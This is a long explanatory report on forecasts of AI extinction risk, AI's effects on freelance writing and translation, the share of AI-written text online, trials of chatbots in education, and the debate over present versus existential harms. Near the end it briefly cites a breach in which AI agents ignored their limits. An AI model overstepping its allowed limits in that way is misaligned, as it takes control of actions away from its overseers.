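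Forecasters have some track record on AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examined a group in which three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to something as bad as extinction. The group's median forecasts for tests related to AI research were mostly accurate. This shows that people with such views can predict next year's test scores, but it is much weaker evidence that they can predict what a superintelligence would do.

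Small changes in wording can also produce large changes in the answers. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the median estimate from one randomly chosen group was a 5% chance that AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment. The median from another group was a 10% chance that this would happen because people were unable to control AI. The second outcome is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely. Similarly, occupations are made up of tasks, but researchers in the 2024 survey expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, and did not expect every occupation to be automatable until 2098, as Portfolio reports.

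When asked for a percentage, the median member of the public gave a 5% chance of human extinction by 2100. When the organisers of the 2022 tournament gave people examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X", the median was about 1 in 15 million. Grace doubts that AI researchers who say 5% mean a chance that small. If they did, it would be hard to explain why so many others say 10% or more, and as far as she knows, the effect of the question's format has appeared in only one study.

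Grace agrees that the forecasts are unreliable but argues that decisions still depend on estimates. A government that lets companies build superintelligence is betting that the risk is small enough, even if no official states a percentage. She would rather use the guesses of many fairly well-informed people than the unstated guess of whoever is in charge. The surveys also show that some people who work in AI are worried about extinction, contrary to a claim that once reassured people. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) likewise accepts that there is no objective probability to discover, but treats experts' estimates as useful for setting priorities.

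Grace's reply is convincing, but it doesn't make a median of 10% more trustworthy than one of 3%. The surveys can't establish whether the risk is above 5%, so they can't support a policy that makes sense only if it is. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that would be worthwhile across a wide range of estimates. That works for cheap measures like better security at AI companies, but less well for deciding whether to halt the development of superintelligence, which would be easy to justify if the risk were 50% but hard to justify if it were 0.01%.

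People can agree on what to do next without agreeing on the probability. At the end of the 2022 tournament, Hadshar and colleagues' survey asked AI experts and superforecasters how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among risks to humanity. Both groups gave AI the largest share, although the experts thought extinction by AI was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. The superforecasters seem to have thought AI risk was receiving too little attention for its size. When asked to divide $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing on any of these risks, they gave the largest share to nuclear weapons.

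## What AI is doing to writing and editing

Researchers have tracked job posts, wages and web pages since ChatGPT appeared, but they disagree about how much of the change AI caused.

Companies used to hire people to write product descriptions. Now an employee can get a draft from a chatbot in seconds, at almost no cost, and have the chatbot correct it too. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala et al., 2026) compared over 36,000 ChatGPT conversations with job posts on Upwork, a large freelancing platform. Content writing, such as blog posts and marketing copy, made up 14.5% of the conversations but about 1.3% of the job posts.

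Clients who still hire writers may pay less. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), a study of freelancers in Bangladesh, cites a 2023 experiment by Noy and Zhang in which ChatGPT cut the time that college-educated professionals spent on writing tasks by 40%. At that speed, a writer can finish two-thirds more texts in a day, so unless clients want that much more text, writers will have fewer hours of work in total. Bouke Klein Teeselink, an economist quoted in Geo News' *'My job is going'* (2026), points out that lower prices could raise demand. But on global platforms far more people want work than there are jobs, so a freelancer who keeps the old price can easily lose the client.

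AI makes text easy to produce, so publishers and readers also have more of it to sort through. It is best at simple, routine texts, which beginners used to learn on.

### Freelance platforms

Clients on freelance platforms can stop hiring from one week to the next, so effects appear there early. Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, studied 79,322 Upwork freelancers from January 2022 to April 2023. They compared people who offered writing, editing and proofreading with people in less affected occupations, before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, which removes any change that hit both groups equally, such as a general downturn. After the release, the writers and editors got 2% fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2% less, relative to the others. Freelancers in the study earned an average of about $200 a month on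 the platform, so a 5.2% loss was around $10 a month.

Other researchers found a much larger fall in the work clients advertised. According to The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs*, job posts for freelance writing fell by about 30% after ChatGPT came out, more than for any other kind of work in the study.

These results can be reconciled because Hui and colleagues counted the jobs each freelancer got, whereas the other study counted job posts. If some writers quit, the rest share the remaining work, so each loses proportionally less than the market as a whole. Hui and colleagues could see only profiles that were still active in April 2023, so they may have missed the people who lost most. They also had only five months of data after ChatGPT's release.

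Researchers also disagree about who suffered most. Hui and colleagues found some evidence that top freelancers lost more than others, perhaps because AI narrows the difference between good and mediocre work. The University of Copenhagen's *AI creates new winners and losers in the labour market* describes a study in which the fall was particularly sharp for jobs lasting one to three weeks and for jobs aimed at people with little experience. Both findings could be right, because a successful freelancer has more income to lose, while a beginner who never gets a first job has no earnings from which to measure a loss. In the Copenhagen study, proofreading, translation between western European languages and writing "About us" pages declined, but creative writing and explainer videos grew.

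The decline has continued. Chin and colleagues found that between early 2023 and early 2025, content-writing posts on Upwork fell at more than twice the rate of posts overall. Over the next year, their share of all posts dropped from about 1.8% to 1.3%. AI probably does not explain the whole decline, since posts in general also fell in the first period. Heavy use of ChatGPT for a kind of work often goes with less hiring, but 20 of the 63 kinds of work did not fit that pattern. Chin and colleagues work for OpenAI and Upwork, which both have an interest in showing that AI reorganises work rather than destroys it, so their finding that writing work declined is more credible.

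### Staff jobs and beginners

The best-known evidence about employees comes from ADP, an American payroll company. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use its records on 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, up to June 2026. They rank occupations by how much of the work language models could affect and divide them into five groups. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% after November 2022 in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young people in the exposed jobs is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier, the shortfall was 15%.

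Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment has not fallen. Employers hired fewer young people into exposed jobs but did not dismiss more of them.

These figures cover all exposed occupations, including software development and customer service, so they don't show what has happened to young writers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also warn that they have not shown that AI is the cause. Exposed and unexposed occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. When the researchers adjust for how many graduates work in each occupation, the gap between the most and least exposed groups shrinks from 18 percentage points to 9. With further adjustments it is 8, which could be due to chance. But if AI mainly replaces knowledge that people get from a degree, adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect.

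In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers in Denmark in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including marketing, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours up to December 2024. People who used chatbots did no better or worse on either measure than comparable people in the same occupation who didn't, and the data rule out an average effect on earnings of more than 2%. According to *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, an account of the same research, the same was true of early-career jobs. Nearly one in five users saved more than an hour on days when they used a chatbot, but most put the time into other tasks.

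The results differ from those of the freelance studies partly because employees have contracts. An employer who needs less copy can give a marketing assistant other work, while a freelancer's client just doesn't post the job.

The comparison groups matter even more. If companies stop commissioning copy, copywriters who use ChatGPT and those who don't will both lose work, so comparing them will show no effect. Humlum and Vestergaard partly address this by looking at employers as well. They found that the firms adopting AI were not responsible for the fall in early-career jobs, which is good evidence against blaming AI for it. However, an agency can lose business because its customers use AI, whether or not the agency does. The Danish records also end a year and a half before the American ones.

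*Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), which reviews the research, reports that studies of online platforms generally find lower demand or earnings for freelance writing and translation. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* calls it premature to claim that AI is harming particular groups of workers. That is reasonable for young employees in general, but it seems too cautious for freelance writers and translators.

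### What writers and translators report

Surveys reach people whom platform data miss, but those who have lost work have more reason to reply, and the responses tend to mix actual losses with feared ones. The University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work* reports on a survey of novelists, and Solym's *Face à l'IA, 37 % des traducteurs littéraires interrogés envisageraient de changer* (2026) reports on one of European literary translators. Bowker and Rodrigues's *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI* (2026) surveys members of Quebec's professional association. CNN's *Like digging 'your own professional grave'* (2026) includes an older British survey of translators.

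| Who answered | Losses they blame on AI | Fears and plans |
|---|---|---|
| 258 novelists in the UK, 2025 | 39% have lost income | 85% expect to lose income |
| 1,785 literary translators in Europe, January 2026 | About 30% have lost orders, clients or better-paid work | 37% have considered leaving in the past three years |
| Translators in Quebec, late 2025 | Many have lost work | 29% are thinking of leaving because of AI |
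| Translators in the UK, 2024 | Over a third have lost work, and 43% have lost income | – |

Even the middle column contains judgements about causes. A translator who loses a client may not know whether the client switched to AI or cut its budget. Some novelists' losses were also in the other work that supports their novel writing. The cause is clearer in a few cases. Harlequin France, a romance publisher, announced that it would end its freelance translators' contracts and use AI, according to Cambrian News' *The human touch*.

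Many translators still have work, but it now includes "post-editing", which means correcting a machine's draft. About a third of the European literary translators had been offered this work, and two-thirds of those refused it, Solym reports. Their association says that the deadlines are usually shorter and the pay worse. For example, if post-editing a text pays half as much as translating it but takes 70% as long, the translator's hourly pay falls by 29%. Holly Parsons, a 24-year-old translator who earns most of her income as a children's activity leader, told AFP that translators often have to redo the whole text at the reduced rate.

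Jessica Spengler, a 52-year-old translator, told AFP that she no longer gets press releases or user manuals to translate, the kind of work translators typically start with. Experienced translators can manage without this work more easily than beginners can. Trainees may also find it harder to get supervision. Of the 48 Quebec translators who could supervise a student placement, 23 had become less willing or unwilling to do so because of AI, though this is a very small sample. Almost four-fifths of the translators who described their careers to Bowker and Rodrigues had more than ten years' experience. If few people replace them, publishers will eventually run short of translators who can tell when a machine's draft is wrong.

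China's translation industry shrank in 2025. According to *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？* (樊, 2026), a Chinese news report, machines alone do nearly 30% of translation jobs there, and people correct a machine's draft in about another 40%. But the official figures leave out technology companies that sell AI translation, so part of the lost output may have moved to them. The number of Chinese translators is still growing by 0.9% a year.

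More copywriters now use AI, but more also say they would get rid of it if they could. In ProCopywriters' *Copywriter Survey 2026* (2026), 74% of 573 respondents used it, up from 59% two years earlier, and 35% said that a client, colleague or employer required them to. The share who said they would press a button to erase generative AI from the world rose from 45% in 2025 to 64%. ProCopywriters does not know why, and someone might press the button for ethical or environmental reasons without having lost any money. Only 5% of employed copywriters were considering going freelance, a more practical sign of trouble because this used to be a normal step for dissatisfied employees.

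The Reuters Institute has figures on how many journalists use AI, but not on how much work they have lost to it. It found that 56% of British journalists used AI for work at least once a week, and that 30% used it at least monthly to check grammar or copy-edit. Such use can leave editors with less work even if no one cuts their jobs. News publishers are also losing traffic from Google searches, which fell by a third across more than 2,500 news sites in the year to November 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *News publishers expect search traffic to fall by more than 40%*. Google's AI summaries, which now answer many questions, probably account for some of the fall, but the figure doesn't separate their effect from other causes.

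### How much published text AI writes

In August 2026, about 24% of web pages contained text that AI had written or edited. This estimate comes from *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a study of 5.1 million pages collected since 2019. The share has risen by about 8 percentage points a year since early 2025, compared with less than 5 points a year in the two years before.

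Software detectors look for patterns typical of AI writing, and they make two kinds of error. They miss some AI text, and they flag some human text. If *p* is the true share of AI pages, *s* the fraction of them that the detector catches, and *f* the fraction of human pages that it wrongly flags, then:

share flagged = *p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

Estimating the share of pages written by AI requires knowing how often the detector is wrong. If a detector catches 80% of AI pages, wrongly flags 3% of human ones, and flags 20% of all pages, the true share is (20 − 3) / (80 − 3), or about 22%. If it wrongly flags 6% of human pages instead, the true share is only 19%. Visokay and colleagues used two detectors and let the error rates vary with language, length and type of site. They estimated the rate of false alarms mainly from pages older than ChatGPT, and the rate of misses from texts whose origin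 they knew. Their estimated range, 22.9% to 24.4%, includes uncertainty about those rates, but it would be too narrow if the latest models write in ways that the test texts didn't represent.

A page counts towards the 24% even if a person wrote it and AI only revised it. The figure also doesn't account for how many people read each page. Among the few hundred sites best connected to the rest of the web, such as those of Wikimedia and the European Union, the share is 11.6%. Among the least connected, which include small-business and personal sites, it is 27.5%.

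Newspapers had a lower share of AI writing in 2025. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran 186,000 articles from 1,500 papers through a detector, which labelled 9.1% as partly or wholly AI-written. If the detector wrongly flags one human article in a hundred, about a tenth of the flagged articles are false alarms. Readers could seldom have known, because only 7 of 200 flagged articles that the researchers read disclosed AI use.

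Dmitry Kobak and colleagues estimated AI use in biomedical abstracts without using detectors. They took words like "delves", which suddenly became much more common after ChatGPT appeared, and compared their frequency with the earlier trend. They concluded that authors had used a language model on at least 13.5% of the abstracts published in 2024. This is a minimum because an author can use AI without including any of these words. Scientists also use AI to review each other's work. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) cites an estimate that AI had substantially changed between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in reviews for AI conferences soon after ChatGPT's release.

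### What editors have done about it

The science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* closed to submissions in February 2023 after receiving hundreds of AI-written stories in a few weeks. It reopened the next month and still refuses work written with AI. Later that year, Amazon responded to the growth of AI books by limiting authors on its self-publishing service to three new titles a day. The journal *Science* first banned AI-generated text, then allowed authors to use AI if they disclosed it.

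Editors enforcing such rules have a harder task than researchers estimating totals, because researchers can subtract the expected number of false alarms, while an editor has to decide about each author. Suppose a magazine receives 1,000 stories, 100 of them machine-written, and its detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. The detector would flag 108 stories, and 18 of them, one in six, would be human-written.

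Real detectors may do worse. Companies advertise accuracy of up to 99.6%, but *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) describes such figures as largely unverified. *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025) points out that detectors also struggle with text that a person wrote and AI then lightly polished. A disclosure rule avoids some false accusations, but it depends on authors being honest.

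### Quality and sameness

In Noy and Zhang's experiment, people who used ChatGPT wrote faster, and independent graders rated their texts 18% higher. The weaker writers improved most. The tasks were short and self-contained, such as press releases and brief reports. A journalist who spends a week on interviews and a day on writing would save much less time. Chin and colleagues also cite research in which AI made people less accurate on tasks beyond its abilities.

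People who write in a second language perhaps have the most to gain. A scientist in Brazil or Vietnam who once had to pay an editor before submitting a paper in English can now get most of the corrections free, though the editor loses the fee. These writers also have more to fear from detection. OpenAI has said it has not released a watermark, a hidden signal that would identify its models' text more reliably, partly because it might stigmatise people who rely on AI for their English.

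AI can improve individual texts while making them more alike. In an experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024), about 300 people wrote very short stories, some with the option of getting ideas from an AI. Readers rated the stories with AI ideas as better written and more enjoyable, especially when the writer was less creative, but those stories were also more similar to one another. Something like this may be happening in journalism. A study of over 40,000 news articles, also cited in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, found that style became more uniform as the use of AI rose, especially in local media. Local papers often share owners and copy, though, so AI may not be the only cause.

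## What AI is doing to education

A teacher who sets an essay on the French Revolution wants the student to read, weigh what historians say and work out an argument. Teachers could once treat a good essay as evidence that the student had done this work, but a chatbot can now write the essay without the student doing any of it.

AI can damage education in three ways. Marks mean less when teachers can't tell who did the work. Students learn less if they use AI to skip work that would have taught them something, although they may learn more if it explains things they wouldn't otherwise have understood. Students and teachers also have less reason to make an effort. Fixing one of these problems may not fix the others. A supervised exam, for instance, measures what students know, but they may still know less than they used to.

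Most students now use AI. Hindustan Times' *Does AI stop children from learning?* reports that 94% of undergraduates in Britain and 93% in Germany do. In the United States, 84% of upper-secondary students said in 2025 that they used it for schoolwork, according to a survey cited in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026). But these surveys don't distinguish students who once asked AI for a definition from those who use it for every essay.

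Students also under-report the uses that teachers worry about. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), some of the 211 American undergraduates were allowed to use ChatGPT while writing an essay. Of those with access, 17% said they had used AI to draft text, but the conversation logs showed that 29% had. The most common use was asking for explanations, at 56%.

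### Higher practice scores, lower exam scores

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known trial, which involved nearly 1,000 students in about 50 mathematics classes at a high school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students practised and then took an exam on very similar problems without help.

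The researchers assigned each class to one of three ways of practising. Some classes had only their books and notes. Others also had a chatbot based on GPT-4 that worked much like ChatGPT. The rest had a version with safeguards. Its hidden instructions included the correct solutions, teachers' notes on common mistakes, and a direction to give hints but not answers.

| How students practised | Practice score out of 100 | Exam score out of 100 |
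|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 28 | 32 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 42 | 27 |
| Chatbot with safeguards | 65 | 32 |

The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. Its answers were right only about half the time, but Bastani and colleagues found that these errors explained little of the loss. They concluded that students had mainly used the chatbot as a crutch. The students' most common message to it was "What is the answer?" They did not notice that they had learned less. Students whose chatbot had safeguards did as well in the exam as the classes without AI, but thought they had done better.

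Because the classes were comparable, the trial is good evidence that the ordinary chatbot caused the lower exam scores. Each exam came straight after the practice, so the trial can't show whether the loss lasted. It also can't show which safeguard mattered, because the safer version both had the solutions and was designed not to reveal them. Today's models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, so they would mislead students less, but students would also have more reason to copy from them.

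### Trials in which students learned more

Contractor and Reyes got the opposite result with an ordinary chatbot. Their students had 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Immediately afterwards, they took a test without AI. Students who had worked without access to the chatbot averaged 56%, and those given access averaged 7 percentage points more. A week later the lead was 4 points, which could be due to chance.

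Researchers usually report such gains in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores are spread. The first gain was 0.28 SD, enough for an average student to overtake about 11% of the class.

The time limit probably helped. Both groups worked for almost the whole 35 minutes, and the students with AI spent more of that time reading and less writing. At home, students can stop as soon as their essay is finished.

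How students use AI may also matter. About 9% of those who used it, or roughly seven people if half the students had access, only had it do the work for them. Graders rated their essays 1.5 standard deviations above those of students without AI, but a week later, when everyone wrote unaided, their essays were no better. Seven people are too few to prove much, and they chose to use AI this way rather than being assigned to. But Contractor and Reyes list six experiments in which researchers steered randomly chosen learners towards using AI as a tutor, and in four of them these learners did better on later tests.

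*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial, with 7,200 students. Instructors designed AI tools for their own courses, such as tutors that ask questions before they explain, unlimited practice problems, and simulated clients to interview. The researchers randomly chose which classes would get the tools immediately and which would wait a term. On supervised exams, students in the classes that got the tools immediately scored 0.32 standard deviations higher than students in the classes that waited.

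That is a large gain for an educational experiment, but the margin of error runs from 0.06 to 0.59 SD. The courses were mostly in applied science and mathematics. Instructors also had technical support and a reason to rethink their teaching, which might have raised scores by itself.

A trial of an AI tutor at the University of Maryland had much worse results. The university planned to offer the tutor to all 40,000 of its students, but the provost asked for a trial first, according to Barshay (2026) in *Same researcher, opposite results*. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly gave 15 of 30 instructors the tutor for their classes. Final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower in classes with the tutor than in other classes taking the same course. Students with the tutor also took part much less in online discussions,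 quizzes and assignments. The estimated drop in grades was more than twice as large among students whose parents had not been to university. Nearly three-quarters of requests to the tutor were for information, explanations or solutions, and fewer than 1% were for feedback on the student's own work.

Li and colleagues think their trial succeeded because instructors were in charge. That can't be the whole explanation, because Maryland's instructors also chose the tutor's course materials and could set it to guide students instead of answering directly. But they were adjusting a finished product, while Li's instructors started from a problem in their own course. The trials also used different measures. Maryland's was final grades, which usually include coursework, so some of the loss there may come from assignments that students never handed in. Students in the classes without the tutor could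 presumably still use ChatGPT, so the trial tested the effect of adding an official tutor, not of using AI in general.

Evidence from one-to-one tutoring is more favourable. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned people preparing for the GRE, an American entrance test for graduate study, to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor. AI and human tutoring produced equivalent gains, but by a loose standard that allowed differences of up to 0.25 SD. Barshay also describes an AI maths tutor offered to 6,000 middle-school pupils in Arizona. Those who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 SD higher than similar pupils who used it less, but this may be because keener pupils practised more.

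Contractor and Reyes calculate an average gain of 0.19 SD across 14 other experiments. Some published averages are far higher, including the 0.87 SD that a widely cited analysis by Wang and Fan reported for ChatGPT. *Substantial Errors Invalidate the Conclusion from Wang and Fan (2025) About ChatGPT* describes errors in how Wang and Fan extracted data from the original studies. Government Technology reports that the journal retracted their analysis in April 2026.

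*Does Generative Artificial Intelligence Improve Students’ Higher-Order Thinking?* combines 29 studies, not all of them randomised, and finds a gain in higher-order thinking of 0.61 standard deviations (SD). The gain was 0.86 SD for students who manage their own studying well and 0.28 SD for those who don't. If that difference is real, AI will widen the gap between the two groups, though it helps both.

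### What happens when students choose

In most trials, researchers or teachers choose the tool and watch students use it. Strömberg and colleagues studied AI use without such control, following 26,811 secondary-school pupils in one Chinese county for up to 30 months and asking them when they had started using AI. By June 2025 about 80% had started. The researchers compared changes in these pupils' marks with changes in the marks of pupils who never used AI.

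After using AI for six months, pupils scored 18% higher on homework and finished the average assignment in 45 minutes instead of 64, but they scored 20% lower on monthly exams taken without it. About four-fifths of the users finished their homework so quickly that they had probably let AI do it. Those who spent as long on homework as non-users saw little drop in their exam scores. The drop grew with use, from about 5% for pupils who used AI for up to an hour a week to 30% for those who used it for five hours or more, according to The Decoder.

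These pupils weren't assigned to use AI at random, so perhaps some lost interest in school first and then turned to AI. Strömberg and colleagues reply that the two groups had almost identical scores until one started using AI, and that only five pupils who weren't using AI saw their scores fall as much within six months. That makes a sudden loss of interest an unlikely explanation for most of the effect. The starting dates are less reliable, because they depend on what pupils reported later.

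Pupils who used AI also did about 7% worse on average in the exams that decide entry to high school and university. Those who had used it for at least two years did 24% worse in the high-school entrance exams and 18% worse in the university ones. These larger figures need more caution, because few pupils used AI before mid-2023 and those who did may have been unusual.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) uses ten years of records from ALEKS, an American online mathematics platform, rather than students' memories. It compares the time students spent on word problems, which they can paste into a chatbot in seconds, with the time they spent on graph problems, which they must work on the screen to solve. In the nearly three years after ChatGPT's release, college students' time on word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems. The fall was 31% in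 high school and 9% in middle school, with no clear change among ten-year-olds. The difference disappeared when someone supervised the students.

The researchers also used supervised placement tests to check what students remembered. The odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% compared with graph problems. If students used to get 70% of the word problems right, they would now get about 64%. In unsupervised tests the odds rose by 85%, which would raise 70% to 81%. A college that relied on the unsupervised tests would therefore see scores on word problems rise while its students were getting worse at them.

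The estimate for supervised tests is imprecise, ranging from a 2% to a 44% fall in the odds, and the records do not show which students used AI. But the Turkish trial, the Chinese exam results and the ALEKS data, which have different weaknesses, all suggest that students who let AI do their exercises learn less from them.

### Brain recordings

A small experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) has had far more publicity. *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025) recorded electrical activity in the brains of 54 people as they wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tools. The ChatGPT group generally showed the weakest connections between brain regions, remembered their essays worst and felt the least ownership of them. Eighteen participants returned for a fourth session, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote without it, and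 the differences did not fully disappear. The researchers suggested that using such tools builds up a "cognitive debt".

Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) replied that a reliable study of this design would need about 159 people. Some comparisons used only two to four essays per group, and the original paper is inconsistent about which group quoted its essays more accurately in the last session. Weaker connections can also reflect a change of strategy or lower motivation. Someone who isn't composing sentences would probably show less of the brain activity that goes with composing them. The experiment suggests that people engage less with an essay when ChatGPT helps to write it, but it gives no good evidence of lasting harm to the brain.

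*ChatGPT produces more "lazy" thinkers* (Georgiou, 2025) found that students who wrote an argumentative essay with ChatGPT reported less mental effort than those who wrote without it. But people can put in less effort and still learn, for instance when they read a clear explanation instead of a confusing one.

### Reasons to make the effort

A student who writes an essay has a reason to understand the subject, because understanding it makes the essay better. Contractor and Reyes point out that this reason disappears if AI writes the essay. The student may then put less effort into reading as well as writing.

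Pupils can get higher grades by outsourcing their homework to AI. Suppose this raises a pupil's homework marks by 18% and lowers their exam marks by 20%, as in China, and that average homework and exam marks are otherwise the same. The pupil's final grade then rises if homework counts for more than about 53% of it. In the first months, before exam scores have fallen far, the grade rises even if homework counts for less. Pupils who do their own homework may also look worse than classmates who don't.

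Students also often misjudge AI's effect on their own learning. Contractor and Reyes asked students who did not have AI how much it would have raised their score in the second test. They guessed 25 percentage points on average, but the actual effect was about 4.

Using AI may also make people give up sooner when they later work without it. The 2026 paper *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* describes an experiment in which 354 people worked on fraction problems, some with an AI assistant. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People who had used AI solved fewer of these and skipped more, even though there was no penalty for wrong answers. The experiment took place in one sitting, so the result may partly reflect annoyance at suddenly losing a tool.

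Teachers lose motivation for a related reason. A teacher who suspects that a student didn't write an essay has less reason to comment on it carefully. Students may also turn to their teachers less. In Maryland, those who used the AI tutor were more likely to say that they asked their instructors fewer questions. However, some of Li's instructors read the chat logs and learned where students were getting stuck, which they could act on.

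### Why detectors don't solve the problem

Detection software analyzes wording, but teachers need to know who did the thinking. The software can miss an argument that a student took from a chatbot and rewrote, and it can flag a student who worked out an argument alone and used AI to correct the grammar.

Contractor and Reyes ran their students' essays through Pangram, one of the better AI detectors. It flagged 86% of the text from students who had used AI only to do the work for them, 21% from those who had used it mainly for explanations, and 6.6% from those who weren't allowed to use it. Some students in the last group may have cheated, and others may have picked up a style that resembles a chatbot's. Another test of Pangram found almost no errors, so false alarms may explain little of the 6.6%, but a teacher can't tell from a single flagged essay which explanation is right.

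Even a low error rate adds up over a school career. If an AI detector wrongly flags 2% of honest essays and a student hands in ten a year, the chance of at least one false alarm that year is about 18%, provided the errors are independent. But they tend to affect the same students repeatedly, because a student's style changes little from one essay to the next. Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford found in 2023 that seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of essays that non-native speakers had written for an English exam. Some detectors have improved since, but not all schools use the best ones. Autistic students may face the same problem, since their writing can also differ from the patterns detectors classify as human.

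### What schools and universities have done

New York City's public schools blocked ChatGPT in January 2023 and lifted the ban four months later. Many institutions have since moved from trying to keep AI out of all work to deciding where to allow it. The University of Sydney, for example, now separates supervised assessments, where it can control the use of AI, from open ones, where students may generally use it.

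Supervision makes marks more trustworthy, as the ALEKS data show. It also reduces the reward for outsourcing homework, because exams count for more. But it doesn't guarantee that students will do the work. The Chinese pupils faced supervised exams that would largely decide their education, yet most seem to have let AI do their homework. They may not have realised how much it was harming them, or may have cared more about finishing that evening. A two-hour exam also can't test whether a student can research a subject for a month.

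An oral exam can come closer, because the examiner can ask why the student rejected an alternative or trusted a particular source. But examining 200 students for fifteen minutes each takes 50 hours of staff time, before any marking. Nervous students and those who speak the language less well may also do worse than their knowledge deserves. None of the trials above tested oral exams, so they don't show whether students learn more when they expect one.

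The evidence on permitted use is better but mixed. Li's trial shows that students can learn more when instructors build AI into a course, but Maryland's shows that access to an official tutor can backfire. Advising students may not be enough. In one experiment that Contractor and Reyes cite, written guidance led students to paste fewer questions into the chatbot but did not raise their exam scores. Requiring students to attempt a problem before they get help, as most of Li's instructors did, seems more promising.

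### Which skills people are losing

Most of this evidence concerns students failing to learn a skill in the first place, which is narrower than the general loss of human skills that the philosopher Nir Eisikovits fears. There is good evidence that students learn less school mathematics when they let AI do their exercises. Strömberg and colleagues found even larger learning losses in politics and geography, though only in one county and without random assignment. Much less is known about whether students who stop using AI can catch up.

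Studies of adults do not show a general decline either. Contractor and Reyes cite a study in which programmers who used AI while learning an unfamiliar set of tools did substantially worse on a later test without it. In another, after using an AI drafting assistant, senior patent lawyers wrote better without AI than they had before, but junior lawyers did not improve. This may be because experienced lawyers can judge a draft and learn from it, while beginners can't yet tell what is good about it.

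Losing a skill matters less if a machine can always do the job. Few people now need to calculate square roots by hand, for example. But Bastani and colleagues argue that AI makes unpredictable mistakes, and that people need the underlying skill to notice them. As models improve, checking their work will matter less for routine tasks, but it will still matter where mistakes could do serious harm or where the AI might not be trying to help.

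These studies are far from showing that a generation can't think for itself. ChatGPT has existed for only four years, so nobody has yet gone through all of school with it, and most experiments lasted between an hour and a term. The losses may also shrink as students and teachers adapt. In the Chinese data, the fall in exam scores after five months of AI use was about 25% in early 2023 but about 16% by June 2025.

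## Why some commentators put present harms first, and the replies

Writers have lost clients to AI and pupils have learned less because of it, while nobody has yet died in an AI takeover. Many commentators think present harms should therefore come first. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay in the magazine Noema by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, argues that the main concern should be the mass suffering that current and near-future technology could cause. Their examples include facial recognition that tracks people, faked videos and biased decision-making systems. They accept that a rogue superintelligence is possible and want some research on it to continue. They object to treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, as the 2023 statement by AI scientists and executives urged.

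The certainty of present harms is a good reason to act on them, but it doesn't by itself justify neglecting a larger harm that may never happen. People fix a leaking roof and also insure the house against fire. Most critics therefore give further reasons for putting present harms first.

One reason to put present harms first is that people can study them, try remedies and see whether they work. Deborah Raji, who researches how to audit AI, complained in 2023 that science-fiction stories distract from "tractable areas that we could start working on today". Richards and colleagues similarly argue that guessing how a superintelligence might trick people gives regulators nothing concrete to do, whereas schools and companies can already teach people to recognise scams and AI falsehoods.

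This argument was stronger in 2023 than it is now. The Hugging Face breach gave researchers a real case of agents ignoring limits, and OpenAI then built a test for that fault and trained a later model to pass it. So some work on loss of control now proceeds by trial and error too. But trial and error can't protect us from an AI that could kill everyone the first time it failed.

The philosopher Nir Eisikovits thinks the deeper danger is the loss of human skills. In an essay reprinted in Scientific American's *AI Is an Existential Threat*, he calls the risk existential "in the philosophical rather than apocalyptic sense". He argues that people who leave decisions about hiring and lending to algorithms get worse at making them. He also argues that recommendation software makes happy accidents rarer, and that ChatGPT threatens the writing assignments that teach students to think critically.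 He thinks humanity will survive these changes, but that people's lives will be diminished.

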